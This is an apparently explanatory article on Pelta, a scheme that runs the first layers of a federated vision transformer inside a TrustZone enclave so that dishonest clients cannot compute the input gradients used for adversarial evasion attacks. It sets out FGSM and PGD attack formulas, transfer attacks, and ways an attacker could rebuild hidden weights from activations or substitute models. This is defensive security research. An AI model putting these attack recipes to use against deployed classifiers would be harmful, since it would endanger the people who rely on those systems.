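# Partitioned enclave execution as a defence against evasion attacks on transformers in federated learning

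## Federated learning, evasion attacks and enclaves

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices holding it. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back to the clients. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard and voice recognition in Apple's Siri.

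Federated learning gives every client a full working copy of the model. A dishonest client can use that copy to prepare an evasion attack, which is a small change to an input at inference time (when the trained model is in use) that causes the model to misclassify it. For example, the model may label an altered photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, even though a person would still see a stop sign.

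In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) proposed a hardware defence named Pelta. It runs the first layers of the network inside an enclave, an area of the device whose memory the rest of the device cannot read, and leaves the other layers on the ordinary processor. They designed it mainly for transformers, the family of networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers. Whether such a partition stops a determined attacker among the clients depends on what the attacker needs from the model and where else they could get it.

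### One round of training

At the start of round t the server holds a set of weights wᵗ and broadcasts them to the clients it has selected. Client k owns nₖ labelled examples. Starting from wᵗ, it runs a few passes of gradient descent over those examples, nudging the weights so that the model's average error falls, and ends with weights of its own, wₖᵗ⁺¹. It uploads these. The server then takes a weighted average:

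wᵗ⁺¹ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖᵗ⁺¹

where n is the number of examples that all the clients hold together, so a client with twice the data counts twice. This rule goes by the name FedAvg. A common variant, FedProx, adds the penalty (μ/2)·‖w − wᵗ‖² to each client's training objective, which keeps a client with unusual data from drifting far from the shared model. Then the next round begins. Xiong and colleagues ran 400 of them in their experiments, with 10 or 100 clients.

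When training ends, every client runs the same weights. A classifier's answer depends only on its weights and its input, so an input that fools one copy fools them all. The attacker does the work once, on its own hardware, and sends nothing during training that the server could inspect. It still has to get the altered input to its victims. It could do this by sending an email to a spam filter's users or, in the case Queyrut and colleagues worry about, by putting stickers on a road sign that a car will see.

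Some deployments make the client's copy of the model hard to read. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, point out that an attacker who wanted Gboard's model would have to break into the app or decrypt its traffic. Pelta is designed on the more cautious assumption that a device's owner can read its ordinary memory.

### The input gradient and two attacks that use it

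Training adjusts a model's weights on fixed data to lower the loss L, which measures how wrong the model's output is for the correct label y. An evasion attack instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise L. The attacker decides how to change the image using the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, it gives how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Back-propagation computes this gradient by starting with the loss at the output and working backwards through the network, multiplying by each layer's derivative, until it reaches the pixels. Pelta aims to block the last steps of this computation, nearest the pixels.

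The simplest attack that uses the input gradient is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value in the image moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. A digital image stores each red, green or blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255, the most common in this literature, lets each value shift by at most 8 levels on the original scale. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. People hardly notice a shift of 8 levels in any of them.

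The model's answer can still change completely, because three thousand tiny shifts in the right directions add up. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly δ · ∇ₓL, the sum over all values of each shift times its gradient entry. If no shift may exceed ε, this sum is largest when every shift has size ε and the same sign as its gradient entry. It then equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

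That estimate holds only close to the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xᵗ, y)) )

Here t counts attack steps instead of training rounds, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that differs from the original image by more than ε back to that limit. Li and colleagues used 10 steps, and Xiong and colleagues used 100. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for it.

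Some researchers limit the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts) instead of the largest shift, which makes the limits hard to compare at a glance. A length of 4.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, shifts each value by about 21/255, much more than a limit of 8/255 allows.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, a 2024 survey, describes two methods for a black-box attacker, who has neither: estimating gradients from the model's responses to many slightly different inputs, or moving along the boundary between inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model and attacking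 that, hoping the result carries over to the real one.

Most of the interesting cases lie between white-box and black-box access, and researchers name them inconsistently. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the public checkpoint (the published pre-trained weights) from which a client's private model started, but not the fine-tuned weights. Xiong and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who works from its own local model. Queyrut and colleagues use "restricted white-box" for an attacker who can read everything except a few layers. A defence that holds in one of these settings may fail in another, and a real attacker could combine all three kinds of knowledge.

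Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, distinguish between knowledge of a model's weights, its architecture, its output scores and only its output labels. They separately list what the attacker knows about the training data, the training procedure and any defence. In their survey of published attacks, knowledge of the model mattered most, but attackers who lacked it could make up much of the difference with knowledge of the data or the training. A federated client knows something about both because it takes part in the training.

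How well does a transfer attack carry over? Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, give a first-order answer. Suppose the attacker steps a distance ε along the input gradient of its own model. Using the same linear estimate as above, the loss on the victim's model rises by

Δ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the victim's input gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, the attack does nothing to first order. If the models are identical, the cosine is 1 and the transfer attack is exactly as strong as a white-box one. Plain federated learning puts every client in that last position. A defender can respond by making the clients' models differ, by flattening their gradients, or by keeping the attacker from computing the gradient at all.

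### One client against the others

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) made the standard measurement of attacks inside a federation in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 simulated clients and trained MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, in several ways. Every client then attacked every other, using ten PGD steps and the length limit of 4.5. For comparison, they added an outsider who attacked using a separately trained FedAvg model.

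Three training schemes formed the baseline. FedAvg gives all clients one shared model, while local training has each client learn only from its own data. FedEM, a personalised method, trains three shared models and gives each client its own weighted blend of them, so clients have related but different classifiers.

Kim and colleagues then repeated all three with adversarial training, the best-established software defence against evasion. During training each client attacks its own current model, adds the attacked images with their correct labels to its data, and trains on the mixture. Formally it looks for weights that minimise the loss under the worst change the limit allows:

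min over w of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

pFedDef is FedEM with adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy, which is the share of attacked inputs that the victim still classifies correctly.

| Training on CIFAR-10 (Kim and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, attack by another client | Robust accuracy, attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
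| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Local only | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| FedAvg, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Local only, adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |

The zero in the FedAvg row is expected, since the clients hold identical copies of the model. The locally trained models misclassify most clean images, so their apparent robustness means little. The striking result is for FedAvg with adversarial training. Its accuracy drops only 3 points from the clean figure when an outsider attacks, but 50 points when the attacker is a fellow client, who computes gradients on the hardened model itself. Some of that gap may be due to a weak outsider, since one who had adversarially trained a substitute model might well have done better.

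Personalisation recovers part of the loss. pFedDef raises robust accuracy against other clients from 30% to 48%, but lowers clean accuracy by 14 points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it raised robust accuracy from 18% to 35% with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached only 16%. The advantage of personalisation also depends on attackers working alone. When Kim and colleagues let up to three clients average their perturbations, attacks on plain FedEM succeeded more often, although pFedDef still resisted them well.

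These experiments are several years old and used one small network, but later measurements on undefended models are no more encouraging. With perturbations limited to 8/255, Li and colleagues found that attacks crafted on a federated ResNet50, a larger convolutional network, transferred to a federated ResNet50 in 99.83% of cases. They also tested attackers who could not read the model and had to train a substitute on their own share of the training data. These attackers reached a transfer rate of about 70% with data from 5 of 100 clients, and about 80% with data from 7. With one client's data the rate was around 3%, but it rose to 36% when the researchers started the substitute from public ImageNet weights and artificially varied the training images. An enclave cannot hide a client's own data from that client, so it cannot prevent the client from training a substitute this way.

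The newest figures, from Xiong and colleagues in August 2026, again show undefended models classifying less than 1% of attacked images correctly. This held for two convolutional networks on two datasets, even when clients had very different data. Xiong and colleagues prove a bound that relates the transfer of attacks between two clients to the difference between the clients' data, and the two correlate in their experiments. However, the differences that FedProx leaves between clients were evidently too small to protect any of them.

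With adversarial training, the same experiments gave 78–84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data and 45–49% when they did not. The higher range is hard to reconcile with Kim's 30%, or with the 39% that Li and colleagues' adversarially trained federated ResNet50 kept under white-box attack at the same pixel limit. Xiong and colleagues describe the attacker's model only as a local surrogate. If that surrogate was not adversarially trained, the defended clients faced an attacker similar to Kim's outsider, and the results would be consistent.

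The evidence for transformers is thinner. Qi and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, across 15 clients and attacked it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 42–46% for methods that produce one shared model, about 43–44% for two existing personalised methods, and 57.5% for their own method. They tested each client's model directly and did not test attacks transferred from one client to another. One baseline classified 42.5% of attacked images correctly but only 39% of clean ones. A strong attack would have lowered its accuracy, so these figures may overstate the robustness of all the methods.

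Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and memory. A ten-step attack on each training image adds ten forward and backward passes through the network. Qi and colleagues needed 4.86 GB of graphics memory to train all the weights of ViT-B/16 this way, though their lighter fine-tuning method cut that to 1.57 GB.

Andreina and colleagues allowed the most heterogeneity, letting each participant choose its own architecture and optimiser and combining the separate models' predictions at inference. Robust accuracy against one strong transfer attack rose by up to 41%. But this approach gives up the shared model, which is the main purpose of federated learning. Pelta keeps the shared weights and instead targets the attacker's gradient calculation.

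### The front of a vision transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of vectors as input, so a vision transformer needs a front end that converts an image's grid of pixels into such a sequence.

ViT-B/16 cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The patch embedding multiplies those numbers by a learned matrix E and adds a learned constant to produce a vector that also has 768 entries. (Larger versions of the model use longer vectors.) Every patch goes through the same matrix.

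The model then places one more vector at the head of the sequence, the class token. It does not come from the image. It is a learned vector, the same for all images, and it collects information from the patches as the sequence passes through the network; at the end the classifier reads its verdict from this position alone. Last comes the position embedding, a learned table with one vector for each of the 197 places, which the model adds to the sequence. Without it the later layers could not distinguish a patch in the top left corner from the same patch in the bottom right. Leaving out the constant in the patch embedding, the whole front end is

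z₀ = [c ; x₁E ; x₂E ; … ; x₁₉₆E] + P

with c the class token, x₁ to x₁₉₆ the patches and P the position embedding. The sequence z₀ then enters a stack of identical blocks (twelve in ViT-B/16), in which the vectors exchange information by self-attention, a learned weighting of each vector against all the others.

E is the only part of this formula that connects the pixels to the rest of the network. The class token and the position embedding don't depend on the image, so they change the values in z₀ but not its derivative with respect to the pixels.

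### Enclaves

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of memory that the processor protects. The two best-known designs are Arm's TrustZone, common in phones and other small devices, and Intel's SGX, built for PCs and servers.

TrustZone divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs Android or Linux and the usual apps, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system. Each memory request carries a mark showing which world it came from, and the hardware blocks requests from the normal world to secure memory, even from a program with full administrator rights on the phone. A program in the normal world can only call a program in the secure world and receive the result. SGX instead lets an ordinary application set aside a protected part of its own memory. The processor encrypts the contents whenever they leave the chip and blocks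 the operating system from accessing that memory.

Phone makers usually use this hardware to protect the owner's secrets, such as fingerprints and payment keys, from malicious software. In federated learning, the owner may be the attacker, so before the server sends secret weights to a device, it needs some assurance that a real enclave will receive them.

Attestation lets the server check which program is running in a device's enclave before releasing the model weights to it. The server sends a fresh random number. The device's trusted hardware or firmware computes a fingerprint of the code in the enclave, then signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the server can encrypt the weights so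 that only this enclave can decrypt them. Attestation establishes that a particular program is running on genuine hardware, but the program may still have bugs, and the owner may still misuse the values that come out of the enclave. SGX has attestation built in, while on TrustZone devices it depends on the maker's own firmware and keys. Queyrut and colleagues chose TrustZone for its wide adoption, speed and support for attestation. They assume the enclave cannot be breached and do not consider side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

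Secure memory is small for practical reasons. A TrustZone device typically reserves it at start-up, which leaves less memory for ordinary apps. Device makers also prefer to keep the secure world simple, since an attacker could exploit any program added to it. In the first generations of SGX, the processor had to encrypt and verify all the enclave memory it accessed, and Intel capped the reserved area at 128 MB.

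Queyrut and colleagues cite a TrustZone memory limit of up to 30 MB in some scenarios, while transformers often exceed 500 MB. Qi and colleagues count about 85 million weights in ViT-B/16 and 292 million in ViT-L/16. At four bytes each, the weights alone take up roughly 340 MB and 1.2 GB. Only 6% of a 500 MB model would fit in 30 MB, so the defender has to choose which few layers to shield.

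## How hiding the first layers withholds the input gradient

The enclave has room for only a few layers, so Pelta puts the ones nearest the image there. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) describes the scheme and tests it on one pair of models against a single attack. A second paper from the same year, by Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, keeps the algorithm and adds more models, datasets and attacks. Both papers simulate the enclave. The code released with the second paper uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on a data-centre GPU, and the experiments imitate secure memory by withholding certain values from the attacker.

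Schiavoni and Queyrut explain the idea in plain language in the LexTech Institute's *Using enclaves against adversarial attacks in federated learning* (2023). They write that Pelta aims to stop a client from reading the whole model, something most people consider infeasible.

### Threat model

The attacker in both papers is an "honest-but-curious" client, meaning one that follows the protocol but inspects everything on its own device. This client is honest only during training, and later uses what it learns against the other clients.

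The client knows the architecture and can run the model on any image. It can read all ordinary memory, including the weights of the clear layers and any gradients the device computes there. Queyrut and colleagues assume that the device computes gradients, as it must during training rounds. A device that only makes predictions keeps less in memory, but anyone who has the weights and activations can calculate the gradients separately.

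The enclave is assumed to be impenetrable. The weights of the shielded layers must also stay secret on their way to and from the server, so Queyrut and colleagues rely on secure channels through which only privileged users can recover data from the enclave.

The papers' discussion of how an attacker might get around the shield rests on two further assumptions. The attacker has no prior knowledge of the first layers' weights, and it has limited time and a limited number of passes through the model before the next broadcast makes its copy obsolete. The time limit ends with training, because the server then stops replacing the model and the attacker can keep working on the final version for as long as the victims use it. The assumption about weights is doubtful for any model that started from a public checkpoint, a case that Queyrut and colleagues leave to future work.

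A client could also feed adversarial images into training to spoil the shared model. An honest-but-curious client does not do this, so Pelta hinders such attacks only by making the images harder to craft.

### The missing factor

Call the boundary activation b. The shielded layers compute b from the image x, and the clear layers compute the loss L from b. By the chain rule, the input gradient is then a product of two factors:

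∇ₓL = Jᵀ · δ

Here δ is the boundary gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to b), which the Pelta papers call the adjoint. J is the Jacobian of the shielded layers, a table with one row for each value in b and one column for each value in the image x. Each entry is the rate at which that boundary value changes with that image value. The superscript T means that the rows and columns of J are swapped, because back-propagation runs from b to x.

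The attacker keeps δ. It takes b from the enclave's output, runs it through the clear layers to get the loss, and back-propagates to the boundary. Every weight this needs is in ordinary memory, so the attacker's δ is exact. What it loses is J. If the enclave holds k layers, J is itself a product, and the full formula reads

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · Jₖᵀ · δ

with J₁ for the layer that touches the image. Without J₁ the attacker cannot get to the pixels, even if it somehow has all the other factors.

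In a vision transformer, where Pelta's shield ends after the position embedding, the missing factor is determined by one matrix, the patch embedding E. In ViT-B/16, each patch has a row δᵢ of 768 numbers in the boundary gradient, and the gradient for that patch's pixels is δᵢEᵀ. The attacker has all 196 rows but lacks the 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights in E. The gradient for each pixel value mixes all 768 entries of δᵢ in proportions that depend on E, so the entries don't correspond one-to-one to pixel values, even though each patch also has 768 of those.

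The shielded layers must be at the front of the network. If the defender shields only the fifth layer, the device still has to train the first four, so the enclave must pass a correct gradient back out to them. The attacker can read both that gradient and the weights of those four layers, and can therefore finish calculating the input gradient. For this reason, Queyrut and colleagues call it useless to mask only an intermediate layer, and they always start masking at the first layer that has trainable weights.

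In some networks, the image feeds several operations. The input gradient is then a sum with one product for each branch. Hiding one branch's Jacobian would be enough to distort the sum, but Pelta hides the Jacobians of all branches as a precaution.

Earlier systems, including GradSec, which Schiavoni co-wrote, used the same hardware to hide a different gradient. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) describes how GradSec protects the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, which can leak private training data. For a layer that computes b = Wx from a single training example, the weight gradient is δxᵀ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to b. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so anyone who reads it can recover the example up to its scale. The input gradient of the same layer is Wᵀδ, which contains the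 model's weights instead of the owner's data and matters only to someone who wants to change an image.

### A worked example

Take an image with just two values, x₁ and x₂, and a first layer that multiplies them by the matrix

W = [[2, −1], [1, 3]]

The layer outputs z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂. The enclave hides the layer's weight matrix W, but the attacker can read everything after that layer. The attacker back-propagates from the loss to the enclave boundary and finds the gradient with respect to z, δ = (1, −0.5). The loss therefore rises with z₁ and falls half as fast with z₂.

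Someone who has W can take the last step, which multiplies δ by the transpose of W:

∂L/∂x₁ = 2 · 1 + 1 · (−0.5) = 1.5

∂L/∂x₂ = (−1) · 1 + 3 · (−0.5) = −2.5

The fast gradient sign method would now raise x₁ by ε and lower x₂ by ε. The loss rises by 1.5ε + 2.5ε = 4ε, the largest increase possible within the limit.

Suppose an attacker without W guesses that it is [[−1, 2], [1, 1]]. The same calculation then gives an input gradient of (−1.5, 1.5), so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. Both moves are in the wrong direction, so the loss falls by 4ε and the model becomes more confident in the correct label than it was before the attack.

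The formula that Andreina and colleagues gave for transfer attacks describes the same effect for a step along the gradient. Shielding leaves the size of the victim's gradient unchanged and affects the attack only through the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the attacker's guess at it. For this guess, the cosine is about −0.97.

A different guess would have made the attack work perfectly. If the attacker uses δ as the input gradient, which amounts to guessing that W is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], it gets (1, −0.5). Both signs are right, so the sign step gains the full 4ε. The attacker needs only the signs of the input gradient and can get them right without knowing W. It can also run the model after each step, so with the bad guess it would see the loss fall and could step in the opposite direction.

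Lucky guesses help much less with a real image. If an attacker picks the signs at random for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, their effects on the loss nearly cancel. The total change averages zero, and its typical size is around 2% of the change the correct signs would produce. The defence therefore depends on the attacker's guess being close to random, and a trained substitute layer or a public checkpoint could make that guess much better.

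### The shielding algorithm

Queyrut and colleagues describe the procedure for any network that can be drawn as a graph. Each node holds a value, and arrows lead to it from its parents, the nodes used to compute that value. The nodes without parents, called leaves, are the image, the weights and the biases (the constants that a layer adds). They number the leaves first, as u¹ to uˡ, and then the computed values, as uˡ⁺¹ to uⁿ, with every arrow running from a lower number to a higher one.

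The main procedure takes up lines 1 to 3. Lines 4 to 11 are a routine named Shield, which calls itself. In words:

1. Select a set S of computed values, the deepest ones that the enclave is to protect.
2. Run Shield on each value in S.
3. Stop.
4. Shield, given a value uⁱ, stores it in the enclave.
5. Look up the parents of uⁱ.
6. Go through the parents one at a time, calling the current one uʲ.
7. Check whether uʲ is an input.
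8. If so, compute the local Jacobian, the derivative of uⁱ with respect to uʲ.
9. Store that Jacobian in the enclave.
10. Run Shield on uʲ, whether or not it is an input.
11. Return when no parents remain.

In line 1, the defender chooses how deep the shield goes. This is the only decision in the algorithm, which does not specify how to make it. The only formal condition is that S contains computed values and no leaves, so that at least one operation separates the image from the clear layers. Queyrut and colleagues expect the first couple of nodes to be enough in practice to spoil the attack and keep the attacker from quickly reconstructing the hidden weights.

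A small layer shows how the recursion works. Its leaves are the image x, the weights W and the bias c. The layer computes z = Wx + c and then a = ReLU(z), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The defender selects a. Shield stores a and moves to its parent, z. It stores z and finds three parents, x, W and c. Since x is an input, Shield also computes and stores the derivative of z with respect to x. It then runs on x, W and c in turn, storing each one and returning because none has parents. The enclave ends up holding everything in the layer, including a copy of the image, which the attacker supplied and already has.

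Taken literally, line 7 would store only derivatives with respect to the image and leave the derivative of a with respect to z outside the shield. Both papers say, however, that the derivatives between successive shielded operations also need masking, because they are factors in the same product. If the shield covered several layers but the later Jacobians lay in ordinary memory, the attacker could use them to compute the gradient with respect to the first layer's output and would lack only J₁, however many layers were shielded. The papers' exemption makes more sense for the weights and biases. The attacker changes only the image and keeps the model fixed, so it doesn't need derivatives with respect to W or c.

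A device that computes no gradients stores no Jacobians, so the algorithm can skip the step that hides them. It must still place the weights and activations in the enclave.

### Why weights and activations go in too

Hiding only the Jacobians would achieve very little, because the attacker could recompute them. For a linear operation z = Wx, the Jacobian is W, so an attacker who can read the weights already has it.

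An attacker can get the same information less directly from activations. Suppose W is secret but the attacker can read z. In the example above, two runs are enough to recover the whole matrix. Feeding in the image (1, 0) gives z = (2, 1), the first column of W, and feeding in (0, 1) gives (−1, 3), the second column. Recovering a bias would take one more run, with an image of zeros. For the patch embedding of ViT-B/16, the same method would need 769 different patches, which fit in four images of 196 patches each.

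For nonlinear operations, the activations also determine the derivative at each point. ReLU's slope is 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative, so anyone who can see z knows this factor of the gradient exactly.

The enclave cannot keep every activation, though. Line 4 stores the selected value itself, but the clear layers need this value for their computation. In their discussion of overhead, Queyrut and colleagues therefore let the output of the last shielded layer leave the enclave at every inference. The protection of the weights then depends on how hard it is to work backwards from that output, so they prefer to shield more than a single linear operation.

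### Hiding adversarial inputs and removing them

Shielding changes who can read the first layers, but the network still computes the same function. It gives every image the same label as before, so it still misclassifies the same images.

In the two-value example, suppose the clear layers compute the score z₁ − 0.5z₂, which in terms of the image is 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂. The model answers "stop sign" if the score is below 0.5 and "speed limit" otherwise. The image (1, 0.5) scores 0.25, so the model correctly classifies it as a stop sign. If each value can shift by 0.1, the image can become (1.1, 0.4), which scores 0.65 and is classified as a speed limit whether W is in an enclave or in plain memory. The attacker with the bad guess moves the image to (0.9, 0.6) instead and fails, because it scores −0.15 and the model still answers "stop sign".

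An attacker could also try all four combinations of signs to find the one that works. A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² combinations, which is too many to try. But the attacker needs only one combination that fools the model, and there may be many.

Years before Pelta, Goodfellow and Papernot argued that hiding a model's gradient does not correct its errors. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), they imagine a classifier that reports only its top label, without probabilities. A tiny change to the image usually leaves this output unchanged, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. However, the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The attacker just has "fewer clues", and can get new ones by training a separate smooth model and attacking that.

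*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes robustness from gradient masking using the decision boundary, which is the edge of the region around an image where the model gives the right label. In a robust model the boundary is further from the image, whereas masking leaves the boundary where it was and only stops the gradient from pointing to it correctly. Tests that rely on the gradient can therefore be badly misleading. One network in the paper's experiments classified 77% of images correctly under the one-step sign attack at a limit of 8/255, compared with 71% of clean images, but classified none correctly under PGD with the same limit.

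The history of gradient masking is the main reason to be suspicious of any defence that withholds gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat gradient masking as a known incomplete defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks. Queyrut and colleagues themselves call Pelta a gradient masking scheme. They acknowledge the criticism as theoretical but answer that the scheme does well in their tests.

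Most defences of this type make the model's gradient useless to everyone, including its owner. The 2024 evaluation, for instance, plotted the loss around an image and found so many spikes that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find an adversarial input. Pelta leaves the loss surface unchanged, and the server, which holds all the weights, can still compute the true input gradient. The operator can therefore measure how vulnerable the model would be without the enclave and plan for that level of vulnerability in case the hardware fails.

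Because Pelta leaves the model's function unchanged, it also does not reduce clean accuracy. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary but usually lowers clean accuracy, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Queyrut and colleagues present Pelta as a supplement to software defences and propose testing the two together. However, adversarial training needs input gradients on every client, so the enclave would have to compute the pixel changes itself and keep the attacked images inside. Otherwise, the training procedure would give each client adversarial images for the shared model.

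Queyrut and colleagues state that the design does not protect against black-box attacks, which do not use the hidden values. Against white-box attacks, the shield has to hold on every device, because all clients run the same weights. A single client that recovered the first layers could compute exact input gradients and pass the weights on to anyone, and the model would then be as easy to fool as it would be without Pelta.

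## Which layers go into the enclave and how much memory they take

Pelta's algorithm lets the defender choose how far into the network the shield extends, within the limits of the enclave's memory. The shield always starts at the input image, but an enclave could hold layers from any part of the network, and several earlier systems shield a different part.

### First, middle and last layers

Suppose the enclave holds some layers in the middle of the network, with clear layers on both sides. The input gradient is then a product of three factors:

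∇ₓL = Aᵀ · Hᵀ · δ

Here A is the Jacobian of the clear layers before the enclave, H is the Jacobian of the hidden layers, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the enclave's output. The attacker can compute A and δ exactly and lacks only H.

During training, the enclave has to pass Hᵀδ to the layers before it, so the attacker doesn't need H. This is why Queyrut and colleagues call a hidden middle layer useless. The attacker can collect Hᵀδ at every step of an attack by submitting the altered image as a training example and discarding the weight update.

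Queyrut and colleagues' argument against putting middle layers in the enclave does not cover two cases. The first is a device that only classifies images. It makes no backward pass, so its enclave takes in one set of values, returns another and never computes Hᵀδ. The attacker then lacks one factor of the product, just as with Pelta. The second case is training in which the clients freeze the layers before the enclave and train only the later ones, so nothing before the enclave needs a gradient.

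The inference-only case has limited use in federated learning because the clients do the training. The operator could disable backward passes in the enclave once training ends, but the attacker may already have crafted adversarial images in the last round. Weights usually change little between late rounds, so those images would probably fool the final model too. Hiding a middle layer makes more sense for devices that receive a finished model and never train it.

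Even on those devices, hiding the middle of a transformer is probably less effective than hiding the front. Each block adds a correction to its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the correction. An attacker who skips the hidden block during back-propagation is therefore approximating H by the identity, which is partly right. Neither Pelta paper tests this. Skipping the patch embedding gives the attacker no similar approximation, because the embedding replaces each patch with a learned combination of its pixels.

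Putting the last layers in the enclave works no better. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) runs the first layers on the ordinary processor and the last ones in a TrustZone enclave. When the device fine-tunes the model, the ordinary processor sends the enclave the correct label. The enclave computes the loss, back-propagates to its own boundary and passes the gradient out so that the layers outside can be trained. An attacker can continue back-propagating that gradient to the input pixels, and can also choose which label to send.

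If such a device only runs inference, the attacker can't read the last layer's weights. This layer is usually a single linear map from a feature vector to the class scores. A federated client has its own labelled images, so it can run them through the layers outside the enclave, collect the feature vectors and fit a new last layer to them. It could also ignore the class scores and change the image to move its feature vector as far as possible from the original.

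An enclave at the front doesn't have to return any gradient, because no trainable layer comes before it. It receives δ from the clear layers and updates its own weights. If the clients train the whole network, the front is therefore the only position that keeps the input gradient from them.

### Partitions that protect other secrets

Mo and colleagues chose the last layers to protect the training data from membership inference attacks, in which someone who has the model tries to work out whether a particular image was in its training set. The last layers of a network hold more information specific to the task and the training examples than the first layers, which respond to general features such as colours.

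They tested the idea on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. With every layer outside the enclave, 84.7% of the images that the attack labelled as training images were correctly labelled. Hiding only the last layer cut this precision to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve. For a residual network with 110 layers, precision fell from 88.3% to 50.6%. Hiding the first layers instead made no significant difference, so a shield over the first layers, like Pelta's, would do little against this attack.

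Gu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *YerbaBuena*, put the first layers in an enclave, but did so to keep images secret from a cloud provider. In their system the user owns the model and sends encrypted images to a cloud server. An SGX enclave there decrypts each image, runs the first layers and passes the result to the ordinary processor, which runs the rest. The enclave also converts the final class numbers into names, so an observer on the server cannot tell from the output what a picture shows.

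Gu and colleagues decide how many layers to enclose by a measurable rule, which Pelta lacks. They turn each channel of a layer's output into a picture and give it to a second, already trained classifier. If that classifier assigns the picture nearly the same class probabilities as the original image, the layer still reveals what the image shows. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For each layer they take the most revealing channel and compute

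r = (smallest D between the image and any channel) / (D between the image and a uniform guess)

where the uniform guess gives every class the same probability. The enclave can stop at a layer if r is above 1 there and at every later layer.

By this rule, the enclave had to hold 4 of the 17 layers in one small network, 3 of 28 in a larger one and 21 of 306 in a DenseNet, whose layers also receive outputs directly from many earlier layers. Those layers accounted for 20.9%, 10.9% and 30.3% of the computation. The condition on later layers mattered in the DenseNet, where the smallest divergence fell from 5.24 at layer 4 to 2.27 at layer 5, below the 3.00 of a uniform guess, so layer 5 revealed more of the image than layer 4.

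This rule does not work for Pelta, because Pelta's attacker supplies the image and learns nothing by recognising it. That attacker is a federated client and can submit as many images as it likes, whereas Gu's enclave accepts only images encrypted with the user's key, which stops an intruder on the server from submitting its own images and studying the outputs.

*Serdab* (2020), a framework for small connected devices, partitions a network across several enclaves. In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe it as shielding the shallow layers to protect the general information they contain. They argue that neither Serdab nor DarkneTZ fully stops membership inference, because an attacker can combine the unshielded layers with a public model, train the result as a substitute, and attack the substitute. The drop to 50% that Mo and colleagues measured may therefore not hold against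 this attack.

### What Pelta shields in each network

Queyrut and colleagues applied Pelta to three families of image classifiers, with a different stopping point for each.

In vision transformers, the enclave holds everything up to and including the position embedding. All the transformer blocks run outside.

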